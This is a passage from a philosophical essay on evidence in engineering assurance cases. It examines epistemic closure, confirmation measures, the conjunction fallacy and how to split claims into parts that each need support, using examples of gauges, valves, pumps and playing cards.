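In Rushby's scheme, an evidential step leads from evidence to a sub-claim. Reviewers weigh the evidence, and if it passes some threshold, they accept the sub-claim as a "settled fact". A reasoning step leads from sub-claims to a larger claim. Rushby wants these steps to be deductive, so that the conjunction of the sub-claims entails the larger claim. An argument is sound if the evidence passes every threshold and every reasoning step is valid. The father who reads the insurer's file may be unsure whether Tim has had an accident, but once he accepts that Tim has not, he reasons as if this were true.

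Rushby prefers deduction partly because assurance cases are too large for anyone to grasp as a whole. Reviewers can check a deductive step without looking at the rest of the case. If the sub-claims merely suggest the larger claim, the step needs another assumption to be deductive. Developers should add that assumption to the argument if they know what it is, but if they don't, they can't estimate how much doubt it leaves.

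Using a claim as a deductive premise lets one infer all of its consequences, including those the evidence did not address. How much this matters depends on what the threshold for acceptance applies to. If it applies to posterior probability, anything that follows from a single accepted claim would also pass. Someone who accepts "zebra" takes no additional risk of error by accepting "not a disguised mule". Deduction from several premises is less safe, because their uncertainties accumulate. Sharon and Spectre (2013), in *Epistemic closure under deductive inference*, argue that one must then either restrict deduction to single premises or remove the uncertainty from known premises. Treating sub-claims as settled facts ignores their uncertainty without removing it.

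Rushby does not settle whether the threshold should apply to the posterior or to a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the claim. His worked example shows why a reviewer might want more than a high posterior. After a system passes its tests, the probability that it is correct is 99.5%, but his assumptions imply that this was already about 98.5% before the tests, and that an incorrect system would have passed a third of the time. With a threshold of 98%, reviewers could have accepted the system without testing it. Rushby admits that he made the numbers up, and he recommends that reviewers consider several quantities and use their judgement.

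A threshold on the strength of support would rule out this kind of approval. It would also remove the guarantee about consequences, because an accepted claim could entail something that would fail the threshold on its own. For example, if the report of an Ace were enough for "Ace of Hearts" to pass, a reviewer who treated that claim as settled could deduce "red", which the report does not support.

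### Deducing that the gauge works

Treating claims as settled can lead to absurd results even when their posterior probability is high. Suppose an engineer reads "normal" on a pressure gauge and accepts that the pressure is normal. She can then deduce that the gauge is reading correctly. If she does this every hour for thirty days, she can deduce that all 720 readings were correct. But she has never compared the gauge with anything else, and a gauge stuck at "normal" would have led her to the same conclusion.

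Each of her deductions is valid, but it is a mistake to treat the results as evidence that the gauge works, because she accepted each reading only by assuming that it did. Sharon and Spectre, in *Evidence and the Openness of Knowledge*, connect such cases to the problem of easy knowledge. They hold that good evidence for a claim can let someone know the claim without letting them know that the means of getting the evidence are reliable.

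The problem could easily arise in a large assurance case, because one sub-claim can support several steps. A team working on cooling might accept "the pressure was normal" based on the gauge reading. Another team might then use that claim to argue that the instruments are accurate, and neither would notice that the argument was circular.

Rushby offers a partial remedy in his treatment of assumptions. He lets reviewers assess an item of evidence on the assumption that the sub-claims listed earlier in the argument are true. The fixed order is meant to prevent circular reasoning. If the engineer lists "the gauge works" before the reading, that claim needs support from somewhere else, and she can't deduce it from the reading. This helps only if somebody thinks to list the claim.

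### Does knowledge pass to known consequences?

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about knowledge. According to the closure principle, someone who knows a claim and competently deduces a consequence from it, while still knowing the claim, also knows the consequence. Defenders of the principle, as *An Open and Shut Case* describes them, consider it a defining feature of ordinary thought and talk. It would be strange if we could carefully deduce something from what we know and still not know it.

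Dretske used the zebra example to argue against closure, the principle that someone who knows a claim also knows whatever she knows it entails. We would ordinarily say that a visitor who looks into the pen knows that the animal is a zebra, and she also knows that no zebra is a disguised mule. But she has done nothing to rule out a disguised mule, so it seems wrong to say that she knows the animal isn't one. A sceptic who accepts closure concludes that she doesn't know it is a zebra either. A defender of closure who isn't a sceptic concludes that she knows both. Dretske concluded that she knows it is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a disguised mule.

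Sharon and Spectre try to show that Dretske's conclusion follows from how evidence works. In their main example, you look at your watch, which reads "3:00", and come to know that it is 3:00. The claim that it is 3:00 entails that if your watch reads "3:00", it shows the correct time. This conditional is false only if the watch reads "3:00" at some other time, so it is true whenever the watch reads something else. Seeing the watch read "3:00" rules out those true cases and none of the false ones, which makes the conditional less likely.

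Suppose that before you look, there is a 10% chance that the watch reads "3:00", and a 0.1% chance that it reads "3:00" when it isn't 3:00. The conditional "if the watch reads '3:00', it is 3:00" is therefore 99.9% likely. Once you see the reading, the chance that it is wrong is 0.1% divided by 10%, or 1%. The conditional is now 99% likely, a drop from 99.9%, although the probability that it is 3:00 may have risen from about 10% to 99%.

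The same argument applies to any claim H and any evidence E that leaves some room for error. H entails "if E, then H", and learning E always makes this conditional less likely. Requiring evidence to support every consequence of a claim would therefore exclude all evidence short of proof. Sharon and Spectre conclude that closure fails for knowledge. They assume that evidence cannot be evidence for a claim whose probability it lowers, and that knowledge of ordinary facts depends on evidence. If you did not know the conditional before looking at your watch, you can't come to know it by getting evidence against it, but you do come to know that it is 3:00.

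### Replies and their costs

Yablo comments that Sharon and Spectre spend much of their effort on territory "long ago surrendered". Few philosophers still think that evidence for a claim must support its consequences, and Sharon and Spectre themselves trace proofs to the contrary back at least to Carnap's 1950 book. Yablo thinks it remains open whether the failure carries over to knowledge. This seems right. The arithmetic about the watch is beyond dispute, but it leads to a conclusion about knowledge only with further premises about how knowledge depends on evidence. Comesaña (2016), in *On Sharon and Spectre's argument against closure*, calls their argument the best he knows against closure, but he also thinks it proves less than they claim.

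Yablo also warns that the watch example may be persuasive for the wrong reason. "If the watch reads 3:00, it is 3:00" sounds like a claim that the watch is reliable. The conditional in the proof is much weaker, since it is false only if the watch reads 3:00 when it isn't 3:00. "It is 3:00" entails this weak conditional, but not that the watch is reliable. Someone who is sure that you can't learn whether a watch is reliable just by looking at it may be thinking of the reliability claim, which closure doesn't let you infer from the time.

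A defender of closure can also say that you knew the conditional before you looked. If 99% is high enough for knowledge afterwards, the conditional's 99.9% might seem high enough beforehand. Sharon and Spectre answer that a high probability is not enough for knowledge. A ticket in a lottery with a million tickets is 99.9999% likely to lose, but most people would say that before the draw its owner doesn't know it will lose. This answer shows that you can't infer knowledge from high probability alone, but it doesn't show that you lacked other grounds for trusting your watch.

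John Hawthorne has defended closure by showing how much else its opponents must give up. He begins with two principles that look hard to deny. If you know a claim, you also know any claim that you know to be equivalent to it. And if you know a conjunction, you know its conjuncts. Since no zebra is a disguised mule, "it is a zebra" is equivalent to "it is a zebra and not a disguised mule". The visitor knows that the animal is a zebra, so she knows the conjunction, and therefore knows that it is not a disguised mule.

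Hawthorne's second argument replaces the principle about conjunctions with one about disjunctions, that anyone who knows A can come to know "A or B" by inferring it. The visitor can infer "it is a zebra or not a disguised mule", which is equivalent to "it is not a disguised mule". An opponent of closure must therefore reject either the principle about equivalence or both the conjunction and disjunction principles. Sharon and Spectre reply that anyone who rejects closure for the right reasons will reject weaker principles too. If they keep the principle about equivalence, they must say that someone can know "A and B" without knowing B. This is hard to accept, although it is less surprising given that evidence can support "Ace of Hearts" without supporting "Hearts".

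Those who keep closure face a different problem. Unless they become sceptics, they must say that the visitor knows the animal is not a disguised mule, although what she saw counts slightly against it. She can't plausibly have learned this by looking. Spectre and Sharon, replying to their critics, insist that nobody can come to know something from evidence against it. So she must have known it already, or had some right to assume it. This is believable at a zoo, because most people have good reason to think that zoos don't disguise mules. It is harder to believe about a type of sensor that nobody has used before.

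Rejecting closure would be inconvenient for Rushby's method, because he wanted reviewers to be able to check each deductive step on its own. If a valid deduction from an accepted sub-claim may not yield knowledge, a reviewer has to look back at the evidence for the sub-claim before relying on the result. Keeping closure doesn't save the reviewer this work, because on either view a developer who relies on a gauge has to give a reason for trusting it that is independent of its reading.

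## Would a better measure of support solve the problem?

Philosophers have proposed many formulas, called confirmation measures, for how strongly evidence supports a claim, as distinct from how probable the claim is. If one of them gave a low score to every claim with an unsupported part, reviewers could set a threshold on that score and would not need a separate rule for conjunctions.

### Three ways to weigh evidence

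Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures to separate the weight of the evidence from a high prior. They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, since weak evidence may fit both equally well. One of the measures they discuss, which Keynes proposed in 1921, compares the posterior with the prior:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Good's measure, which grew out of his codebreaking work with Turing during the Second World War, compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false:

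Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, from 1952, uses the same two likelihoods but always lies between −1 and 1:

KO(C, E) = [P(E | C) − P(E | not-C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not-C)]

All three measures are positive when the evidence raises the claim's probability, negative when it lowers it, and zero when it leaves it unchanged. The claim's odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the evidence multiplies these odds by the ratio inside Good's logarithm.

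When we learn that a card is an Ace, the probability of "Ace of Hearts" rises 13-fold, from 1/52 to 1/4, so Keynes's measure is log 13. The odds rise 17-fold, from 1/51 to 1/3, so Good's measure is log 17. The probability of drawing an Ace is 1 if the card is the Ace of Hearts and 3/51, or 1/17, if it is not, so Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is (1 − 1/17) / (1 + 1/17), or about 0.89, close to its maximum of 1. Yet all three measures give "Hearts" a score of zero. Keynes's measure also gives "Ace of Hearts" the same score as "Ace", whose probability rises 13-fold too, from 1/13 to 1.

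The measures can disagree about which evidence is stronger. Keynes's measure is based on the ratio of a claim's probability after the evidence to its probability before. Evidence that proves a claim that started at 50% only doubles its probability, so this measure rates it as weaker than evidence that raises a claim from one in a million to one in a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some consensus that there are compelling objections to measures based on this ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby are not very concerned about which measure is used, because they expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong. They recommend using the ideas informally instead of making any score a rigid criterion.

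Used this way, the measures can help engineers decide what evidence to look for. Suppose a system has passed many tests, and engineers are 99% sure that it would pass the next batch. Passing that batch can multiply the probability that the system is correct by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If they are only 60% sure that an analysis of the code would find no faults, a clean result could multiply the probability of correctness by up to 1.67. This is Bloomfield and Rushby's reason for preferring diverse evidence to more evidence of the same kind.

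### A score for the whole oracle

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, apply Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure to a test oracle, which engineers use to judge whether a test's outcome is correct. The claim is that the oracle is sound, and the evidence is that it performed well against the previous version of the system. But the requirements have changed a little since then, and the evidence is no guide to how well the oracle handles the changed ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the measure is zero and the evidence has no value.

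Bloomfield and Rushby are right about the gap in the evidence, but the measure would not normally be zero for the claim as they state it. "The oracle is sound" is a conjunction, because the oracle has to be sound for both the unchanged requirements and the changed ones. Suppose each conjunct is 80% likely and the two are independent. Suppose also that an oracle that is sound for the unchanged requirements was certain to perform well, and that any other oracle had a 20% chance of doing so. Then a sound oracle was certain to perform well, while an unsound one had a 56% chance, because some unsound oracles are unsound only for the changed requirements. The whole claim therefore scores 0.29, and only the conjunct about the changed requirements scores zero. Bloomfield and Rushby found the gap by considering the changed requirements separately, and a positive score for the whole claim could have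 hidden it.

### A conjunct held up by its prior

"Ace of Hearts" is still improbable after the report of an Ace, so a reviewer who required both a high score and a high posterior would reject it. But a claim can pass both tests and still have an unsupported conjunct.

Suppose a cooling system needs a relief valve and a backup pump. Engineers give the valve a 50% chance of working and the pump a 95% chance, and they think the two are independent. They test the valve and become 99% confident that it works, but nobody tests the pump. The probability that both work rises from 0.475 (0.5 × 0.95) to about 0.94 (0.99 × 0.95). The odds rise about 17-fold, and Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is 0.89, the same as for "Ace of Hearts".

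After the test, the claim that both parts work has a high posterior and a high score, but the test provided no support for the claim that the pump works. The pump's 95% probability of working was an assumption before the test and still is. The calculation is the same whether that figure comes from habit or from years of records on identical pumps. If it comes from records, it may be a good assumption, and the assurance case should include them.

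If the engineers should have been only 60% confident in the pump, the probability that both parts work is about 0.59, not 0.94. Keynes's measure is the same either way, because the pump's probability appears in both the prior and the posterior and cancels out.

### The Linda experiment

People may make a similar mistake without using any formula. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests as a student. They then ranked statements about her by probability. A large majority ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This is called the conjunction fallacy, because a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its conjuncts.

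People also make the error when they give numbers, although perhaps less often. In *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation in relation to the conjunction fallacy*, Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) asked 80 students and staff at an English university to rate the statements from 0 to 100, and 36% made the error. The average ratings were 70 for "feminist", 40 for "bank teller" and 44 for both together.

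Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge by resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Another explanation, which Bloomfield and Rushby also offer for the disease problem, is that people report support instead of probability. Suppose that 5% of women Linda's age are bank tellers and a fifth of those are feminists, so 1% are feminist bank tellers. Among women who also fit the description, suppose that 3% are bank tellers and four-fifths of those are feminists, so 2.4% are feminist bank tellers. The description lowers the probability of "bank teller" from 5% to 3% and raises that of "feminist bank teller" from 1% to 2.4%. The conjunction therefore has more support, although it is still less probable than "bank teller" alone.

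*Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy* (Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori, 2008) showed that this explanation doesn't depend on the choice of confirmation measure. It also distinguished the explanation from the view that people are making no error. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, think the explanation refutes the charge of fallacy. This seems too generous, because many people would also rather bet on "feminist bank teller" than on "bank teller" for the same reward. *The degree of epistemic justification and the conjunction fallacy* (Shogenji, 2012) points out that misunderstanding the word "probable" can't excuse such a bet.

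### Do people really report support?

If they do, the error should depend on whether the description supports the added conjunct, not on how probable that conjunct is. "Feminist" is both supported and probable, so the Linda experiment can't separate the two explanations. In 2013, Tentori, Crupi and Russo published four experiments designed to do so. In one of them, as Fisk and colleagues describe it, participants read about someone with a degree in violin performance. The conjunctions paired "is an expert mountaineer" with either "gives music lessons" or "owns an umbrella". Owning an umbrella is very common, but a violin degree doesn't make it more likely. Participants made the error more often with "gives music lessons", as the support reading predicts.

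Two of the other experiments gave no description, so any support had to come from the other conjunct. Italian students considered whether a person was American and overweight, or American and owned an umbrella. Being American makes being overweight more likely but has little bearing on owning an umbrella, and the results again favoured the support reading.

Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, accept these findings but show that another theory fits them too. In their model, people judge features one at a time, first "feminist" and then "bank teller", and the first judgement changes the second. One version of the model gives Linda a 7% chance of being a bank teller, a 29% chance of being a feminist bank teller, and a 6% chance of being a bank teller who owns black shoes. Black shoes are common but the description doesn't support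 them, so Tentori and colleagues would expect this pattern. Busemeyer and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit the results and concede that it needs more assumptions. Still, their model shows that the experiments alone don't establish that people are measuring support.

Other experiments have been less favourable. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) tested the earlier account by Crupi and colleagues in three experiments and found that support was at best weakly relevant to the error. Defenders replied with new data and argued that the results did not undermine their account. In the study by Fisk and colleagues, participants who thought a description gave more support to the added conjunct also rated that conjunct as more probable, but they were not significantly more likely to make the error. Participants did make it more often when they thought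 the description counted against the other conjunct, which fits the account. The added conjunct had support, on average, in every story used in the study, so the study tests whether more support produces more errors. The violin experiment instead compared a supported conjunct with an unsupported one.

The support reading is plausible for some cases, but the evidence does not settle whether it explains the error in general. Bloomfield and Rushby find it encouraging because it suggests that confirmation measures correspond to an ability people already have. If so, that ability could mislead a reviewer as well as help. In the Linda experiment, it would lead people to prefer a conjunction because one conjunct has support, and to overlook the other.

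Bloomfield and Rushby recognize this danger. They note that "feminist bank teller" entails "works outside the home", since a bank teller does, but nothing in the description of Linda directly supports that consequence. In an assurance case, they would not accept the description as enough to establish that she is a feminist bank teller, because it doesn't establish that she is a bank teller.

### A measure built for conjunctions

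Shogenji designed a measure with conjunctions in mind. He starts from the aim of gaining true beliefs without gaining false ones. Like Huber, he therefore weighs how plausible a claim is against how informative it is. He measures a claim's information as −log₂ P(C), so a claim with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. If evidence raises that probability to 1/2, we have gained 2 of the 3 bits. The degree of justification is the share gained, here 2/3:

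J(C, E) = [log P(C | E) − log P(C)] / [−log P(C)] = 1 − log P(C | E) / log P(C)

The score is 1 if the evidence makes the claim certain and 0 if the evidence makes no difference.

Shogenji wanted a measure of support that meets what he calls the general conjunction requirement. The requirement applies to claims that are independent of one another, both before the evidence and given the evidence. If every claim reaches a threshold of support, their conjunction should reach it too, and if every claim falls short, their conjunction should also fall short.

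The usual measures fail this requirement. Suppose ten independent claims each rise in probability from 50% to 95%. Each passes a posterior threshold of 90%, but the probability that all ten are true is only about 60%. Keynes's measure fails in the opposite direction. If the threshold is a tenfold rise in probability, each claim falls short because its probability has not doubled, but the conjunction passes because it becomes about 613 times as probable. On Shogenji's measure, each claim scores 0.93 and so does the conjunction, because combining the claims multiplies the logarithms of the prior and posterior probabilities by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged.

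Other formulas also meet the requirement, but Shogenji proves that they all rank cases in the same order as his. *Confirmation and justification. A commentary on Shogenji's measure* reaches the same result. No other measure would therefore be better for anyone who accepts the requirement.

Shogenji also uses his measure to explain the Linda experiment. He suggests that people are used to choosing the better justified claim and still do so when asked for the more probable one. *Shogenji's measure of justification and the inverse conjunction fallacy* (2013) objects that people make a closely related error even when they have no explicit evidence, so it is hard to see what degree of justification they could be responding to. This objection is about how people actually reason, and the measure could still be a good guide to how they ought to weigh evidence.

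### An average of the conjuncts

Shogenji's requirement applies only when the claims all pass or all fail, and here "Ace" passes while "Hearts" fails. The report of an Ace makes "Ace" certain, so it scores 1, while "Hearts" scores 0. "Ace of Hearts" scores 1 − log(1/4) / log(1/52), or about 0.65, but "Red", which it entails, scores 0. Shogenji accepts that a claim can be better justified than its consequences, and infers that if knowledge requires a certain degree of justification, it doesn't always pass to known consequences.

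When conjuncts are independent in Shogenji's sense, the score for their conjunction is the average of their separate scores, weighted by how much information each one carries. "Ace" scores 1 and carries 3.7 bits, while "Hearts" scores 0 and carries 2 bits, so their conjunction scores 3.7/5.7, or about 0.65.

This weighting makes the cooling system look even better. The pump was already 95% likely to work, so "the pump works" carries only 0.07 bits, compared with 1 bit for "the valve works". The pump's score of zero hardly affects the average, so the claim that both work scores 0.92. The more confident the engineers were in an untested part, the less its lack of support lowers the score. A reviewer needs the opposite, because people are unlikely to check a part that everyone takes for granted.

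| Claim | Prior | Posterior | Rise in probability (Keynes) | Rise in odds (Good) | Kemeny and Oppenheim | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | 1/13 | 1 | 13-fold | unlimited | 1 | 1 |
| Hearts | 1/4 | 1/4 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Ace of Hearts | 1/52 | 1/4 | 13-fold | 17-fold | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Red | 1/2 | 1/2 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| The valve works | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2-fold | 99-fold | 0.98 | 0.99 |
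| The pump works | 0.95 | 0.95 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Both work | 0.475 | 0.94 | 2-fold | 17-fold | 0.89 | 0.92 |

### Why no other formula would do better

Suppose a second team of engineers starts out 69% confident in the valve and 69% confident in the pump. They test both, and their confidence in each rises to 97%. The probability that both work then rises from about 0.475 to about 0.94, as it did for the team that tested only the valve.

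Any measure that depends only on the prior and posterior of the conjunction must give both teams the same score. Some measures also depend on the prior probability of the evidence, but we can suppose that this was the same for both teams too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a basic postulate of probabilistic theories of confirmation is that the degree of confirmation depends only on the probabilities of the claim, the evidence and the two together. No such measure can distinguish the team that tested the pump from the team that assumed it would work.

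We therefore can't tell from a single score for a conjunction whether every conjunct has support, whatever the formula. To find out, we can score each conjunct separately with almost any of these measures, since they all equal zero when the evidence has not changed the conjunct's probability.

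## What counts as a separate part of a claim?

To score each conjunct separately, we have to know what the conjuncts are. "The valve works and the pump works" seems to have two, but we can write the same claim as a conjunction in many other ways, and whether every conjunct has support depends on which we choose. Philosophers came to this problem partly through a puzzle about adding unrelated claims.

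### Adding an unrelated claim

Suppose evidence E supports a claim H, and someone adds a claim X that makes no difference to how strongly H predicts the evidence:

P(E | H and X) = P(E | H)

Evidence E supports a claim H exactly when H makes E more likely, so that P(E | H) is greater than P(E). Adding an unrelated claim X doesn't change this probability. P(E | H and X) equals P(E | H), so E also supports "H and X". A successful valve test therefore supports "the valve works and it will rain in Lima tomorrow". Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction.

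James Hawthorne and Branden Fitelson answered in 2004 that the evidence does support "H and X", but less than it supports H alone. This is true of the cooling system, where the valve test multiplied the odds of "the valve works" by 99 but the odds of "both work" by only 17. *Irrelevant Conjunction* (Crupi and Tentori, 2010) shows that this answer holds for six of the eight confirmation measures it lists. One exception is the ratio of posterior to prior, which is about two for both claims.

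Pitts defends the ratio measure in *Irrelevant conjunction and the ratio measure or historical skepticism*. On this measure, seeing white swans supports "all swans are white and all lions are brave" exactly as much as it supports "all swans are white". He thinks this is ideal, because the claim about lions is irrelevant and gets no support of its own. That seems harmless as long as someone looks at the claim about lions separately.

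Crupi and Tentori found a worse problem when the evidence counts against H. Suppose a bad test result lowers the probability that the valve works from 50% to 10%, a drop of 40 percentage points. If we add the claim that an unrelated coin toss landed heads, the probability of the conjunction falls from 25% to 5%, a drop of only 20 points. With a second coin, the drop is 10 points. A developer whose claim has failed a test could apparently make the evidence against it look weaker by adding unrelated claims.

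If we measure support by the ratio, the fall is fivefold each time, so the coins don't help. But the ratio also fails to penalise irrelevant conjuncts when the evidence is favourable. Each of the eight measures gets one of the two cases right, and none gets both. Crupi and Tentori therefore favour another measure, which compares the change in probability with the largest change that was possible in that direction:

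Z(C, E) = [P(C | E) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)] if the probability rises

Z(C, E) = [P(C | E) − P(C)] / P(C) if it falls

After the failed test, the score is −0.8 with or without the coins. After the successful test, it is 0.98 for the valve and 0.89 for the valve and pump together.

One could instead accept that adding an irrelevant conjunct to a claim weakens the evidence against it as well as the evidence for it. Crupi and Tentori object that evidence can refute a claim outright. If the valve is in pieces on the floor, "the valve works" is certainly false, and so is "the valve works and the coin landed heads". It would be odd to say the evidence counts less against the second claim.

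This is a good argument for their measure, but it still gives the conjunction a single high score, which doesn't reveal the untested pump.

### Three ways to split the Ace of Hearts

Any claim H is equivalent to this conjunction, whatever the evidence E is:

(H or E) and (H or not-E)

If H is true, both conjuncts are true. If H is false, the first conjunct requires E and the second requires not-E, so they can't both be true.

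When we learn E, the first conjunct becomes certain. The second becomes less likely unless E proves H, and the proof is short. "H or not-E" is false only if E is true and H is false. Before the evidence, the probability of this was P(E and not-H). Afterwards it is P(not-H | E), which equals P(E and not-H) / P(E). Since P(E) is less than 1, the probability that the conjunct is false has gone up. Subtracting one from the other shows that the conjunct has lost:

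[1 − P(E)] × [1 − P(H | E)]

"H or not-E" is another way of writing "if E, then H", the conditional that became less likely when you looked at your watch. This conditional is also one half of a conjunction equivalent to H. If we allowed claims to be split this way, a rule that every conjunct must have support would therefore reject every claim that the evidence leaves uncertain.

For the Ace of Hearts, the second conjunct is "not an Ace, or the Ace of Hearts". It is true of 49 of the 52 cards in the deck but only one of the four Aces, so learning that the card is an Ace lowers its probability from 49/52 to 1/4.

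Other splits make the rule too lenient. "The Ace of Hearts" is also equivalent to "not a Two, and either a Two or the Ace of Hearts". Learning that the card is an Ace supports both conjuncts.

| How we split "Ace of Hearts" | First conjunct | Second conjunct |
|---|---|---|
| "An Ace" and "a Heart" | 4/52 → 1 | 13/52 → 13/52 |
| "An Ace" and "not an Ace, or the Ace of Hearts" | 4/52 → 1 | 49/52 → 13/52 |
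| "Not a Two" and "a Two, or the Ace of Hearts" | 48/52 → 1 | 5/52 → 13/52 |

Once we know that the card is an Ace, each version of the second conjunct is true only if the card is the Ace of Hearts, so its probability is always 13/52, or 1/4. Its initial probability depends on how we wrote the claim, so the same evidence for the same claim can leave the second conjunct unchanged, less likely or more likely.

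### Popper and Miller's argument against induction

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, split a hypothesis H into "H or E" and "H or not-E" to argue that evidence never gives inductive support to anything.

The change in H's probability is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of the two conjuncts. In the card example, "H or E" gains 48/52 and "H or not-E" loses 36/52, so "Ace of Hearts" gains 12/52. "H or E" follows deductively from the evidence. Popper and Miller described "H or not-E" as all of H that goes beyond the evidence, and its probability always falls. They concluded that all probabilistic support is really deductive, and called their argument "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of probability".

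Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that the gain in the first conjunct, "H or E", is purely deductive. He argues that deduction is all or nothing, whereas this gain comes in degrees. In both of his examples, the evidence lowers the probability of "H or not-E" from 80% to 60% and raises that of "H or E" to 100%. In one example "H or E" starts at 70%, so H gains 10 points overall. In the other it starts at 90%, so H loses 10 points. The logical relations between the evidence and the claim are the same in both examples, so they can't explain why the evidence supports H in one and counts against it in the other.

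A more common objection is that "H or not-E" is not the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains that much of what H entails follows only from the two conjuncts together. In the card example, "a Heart" goes beyond "an Ace", but it follows neither from "an Ace" nor from "not an Ace, or the Ace of Hearts", which is also true of the King of Spades. Popper and Miller replied that anyone who believes in induction should find a better way to describe what goes beyond the evidence.

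*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that this challenge begs the question. If we divide H's gain between a deductive part and an inductive part, and require the deductive part to gain at least as much as H, then no split leaves any gain for the inductive part. But we have no reason to require this, because a consequence can gain less than the claim that entails it. In the third split above, "not a Two" gains only 4/52, while "Ace of Hearts" gains 12/52. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* likewise treats the theorem as a special case of a more general and less surprising result.

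I think these replies successfully defend induction. But they don't change the arithmetic, so a rule for conjunctions still has to specify which consequences of a claim need support.

### Which consequences are parts?

Nelson Goodman proposed that evidence confirms a claim only if it raises the probability of every component of the claim. In an example from Morton's (2014) review of Yablo's book *Aboutness*, Goodman draws the first of four coins from his pocket, and it is copper. This makes it more likely that all four are copper, but only because one of them has turned out to be. It needn't make the next coin any more likely to be copper, so by Goodman's standard it doesn't confirm that all four are.

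Maher objects that a claim could meet this standard and still be improbable, and that it is hard to say what counts as a component. If every logical consequence counts, no claim can be confirmed.

Gemes, in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, tries to say which consequences of a claim count as separate parts of it. He imagines a mother whose daughters, Laura and Sophie, have taken the bar exam. Her secretary remembers only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. The mother is relieved, because this makes it more likely that both passed. If each daughter had an even and independent chance of passing, the news raises the probability that both passed from 1/4 to 1/3. But it lowers the probability that Sophie passed from 1/2 to 1/3, so the mother has little reason for relief.

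Gemes starts from a language with basic sentences, such as "Laura passed" and "Sophie passed", from which we build all the others. A consequence A of H is a "content part" of H if two conditions hold:

- A is not true by logic alone.
- We can write A in such a way that H has no stronger consequence using only the basic sentences in A.

"Laura passed or Sophie failed" is not a content part of "both passed", because "both passed" also entails the stronger "Laura passed", which uses only basic sentences already in the disjunction. Evidence "really confirms" a claim, in Gemes's sense, if it raises the probability of the claim and of all its content parts. Like Yablo, Gemes thinks Hempel's special consequence condition was really about parts.

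If the basic sentences are "the card is an Ace" and "the card is a Heart", the content parts of "Ace of Hearts" are "an Ace", "a Heart" and the whole claim. "Not an Ace, or the Ace of Hearts" is not a content part, because "a Heart" is stronger and uses no other basic sentences. Learning that the card is an Ace doesn't raise the probability of "a Heart", so it doesn't really confirm "Ace of Hearts", which is the answer Bloomfield and Rushby want.

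But the answer depends on the choice of basic sentences. If we describe the deck with 52 of them, one for each card, "Ace of Hearts" has no content part except itself, and the report of an Ace really confirms it. "Red" is a part of "Ace of Hearts" if it is a basic sentence and we add the rule that Hearts are red, but not if we have to write it as "a Heart or a Diamond", because "a Heart" is stronger. An assurance case could have the same problem, since a developer who treats "the system is safe" as a basic sentence gives the reviewer no parts to check.

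### Genuine confirmation and subject matter

In a related proposal, Gerhard Schurz defines a claim's "content elements" as the consequences that we can't break into shorter conjuncts and that contain no idle material. Material is idle if we could replace it with anything and the claim would still entail the result. "H or not-E" fails this test because H entails "H or anything". Evidence gives a claim full "genuine confirmation" if it raises the probability of every part that goes beyond the evidence, where a part is a content element or a conjunction of them. *Genuine Coherence as Mutual Confirmation Between Content Elements* (2017) applies the same idea to the question of what counts as a single belief, which arises when we ask how well a set of beliefs fits together.

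Schurz also allows partial genuine confirmation, where the evidence fully supports at least one part that goes beyond it and doesn't lower the probability of any part. This distinguishes two cases that a single score does not. After the valve test, "both work" is partially confirmed, because "the valve works" goes beyond the test result and has become more probable. After the report of an Ace, "Ace of Hearts" is not even partially confirmed, because the only part that became more probable independently of the rest is "an Ace", which just repeats the report.

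Full genuine confirmation matters if we want to approach certainty. If the pump is 95% likely to work and no evidence bears on it, no amount of testing the valve can make it more than 95% likely that both work.

Schurz's definition also depends on language, since a claim that is short in one vocabulary may be long in another. Yablo tries to avoid this by looking at what makes a claim true. As Morton explains, one claim is part of another when the reasons that determine whether the first is true are among those that determine whether the second is true. In an example 3:AM Magazine takes from Yablo, "all crows are black" implies that all crows are black or on fire. But whether a crow is on fire has nothing to do with what makes the original claim true, so this consequence is not part of that claim.

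In the card example, Yablo's account clearly implies that "not an Ace, or the Ace of Hearts" is not part of "Ace of Hearts". The card's being a King would make the disjunction true, but it is not among the things that could make "Ace of Hearts" true. The account does count "a Heart" as a part.

Whether "red" is a part of "Ace of Hearts" is harder to settle, because it depends on what makes a card red. If a card is red because of the ink on it, and being a Heart involves having that ink, then "red" is a part of "Ace of Hearts". If being a Diamond is one of the things that make a card red, then "red" is not a part. We no longer have to choose a vocabulary, but we have to decide what makes claims true, and Morton notes that Yablo's account of this is unfinished.

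Yablo (2026) now argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that the way evidence is true also matters. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and we learn that at least one landed heads. If we learn this from a sign that appears unless both coins land tails, the probability of two heads is 1/3. If we see one coin land heads but can't tell whose it is, the probability is 1/2. Yablo concedes that we could instead include the circumstances in our description of the evidence. This seems simpler for assurance. A log entry that "at least one pump started" is a poor measured claim unless it also records how this was established.

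### Conjuncts that an engineer can use

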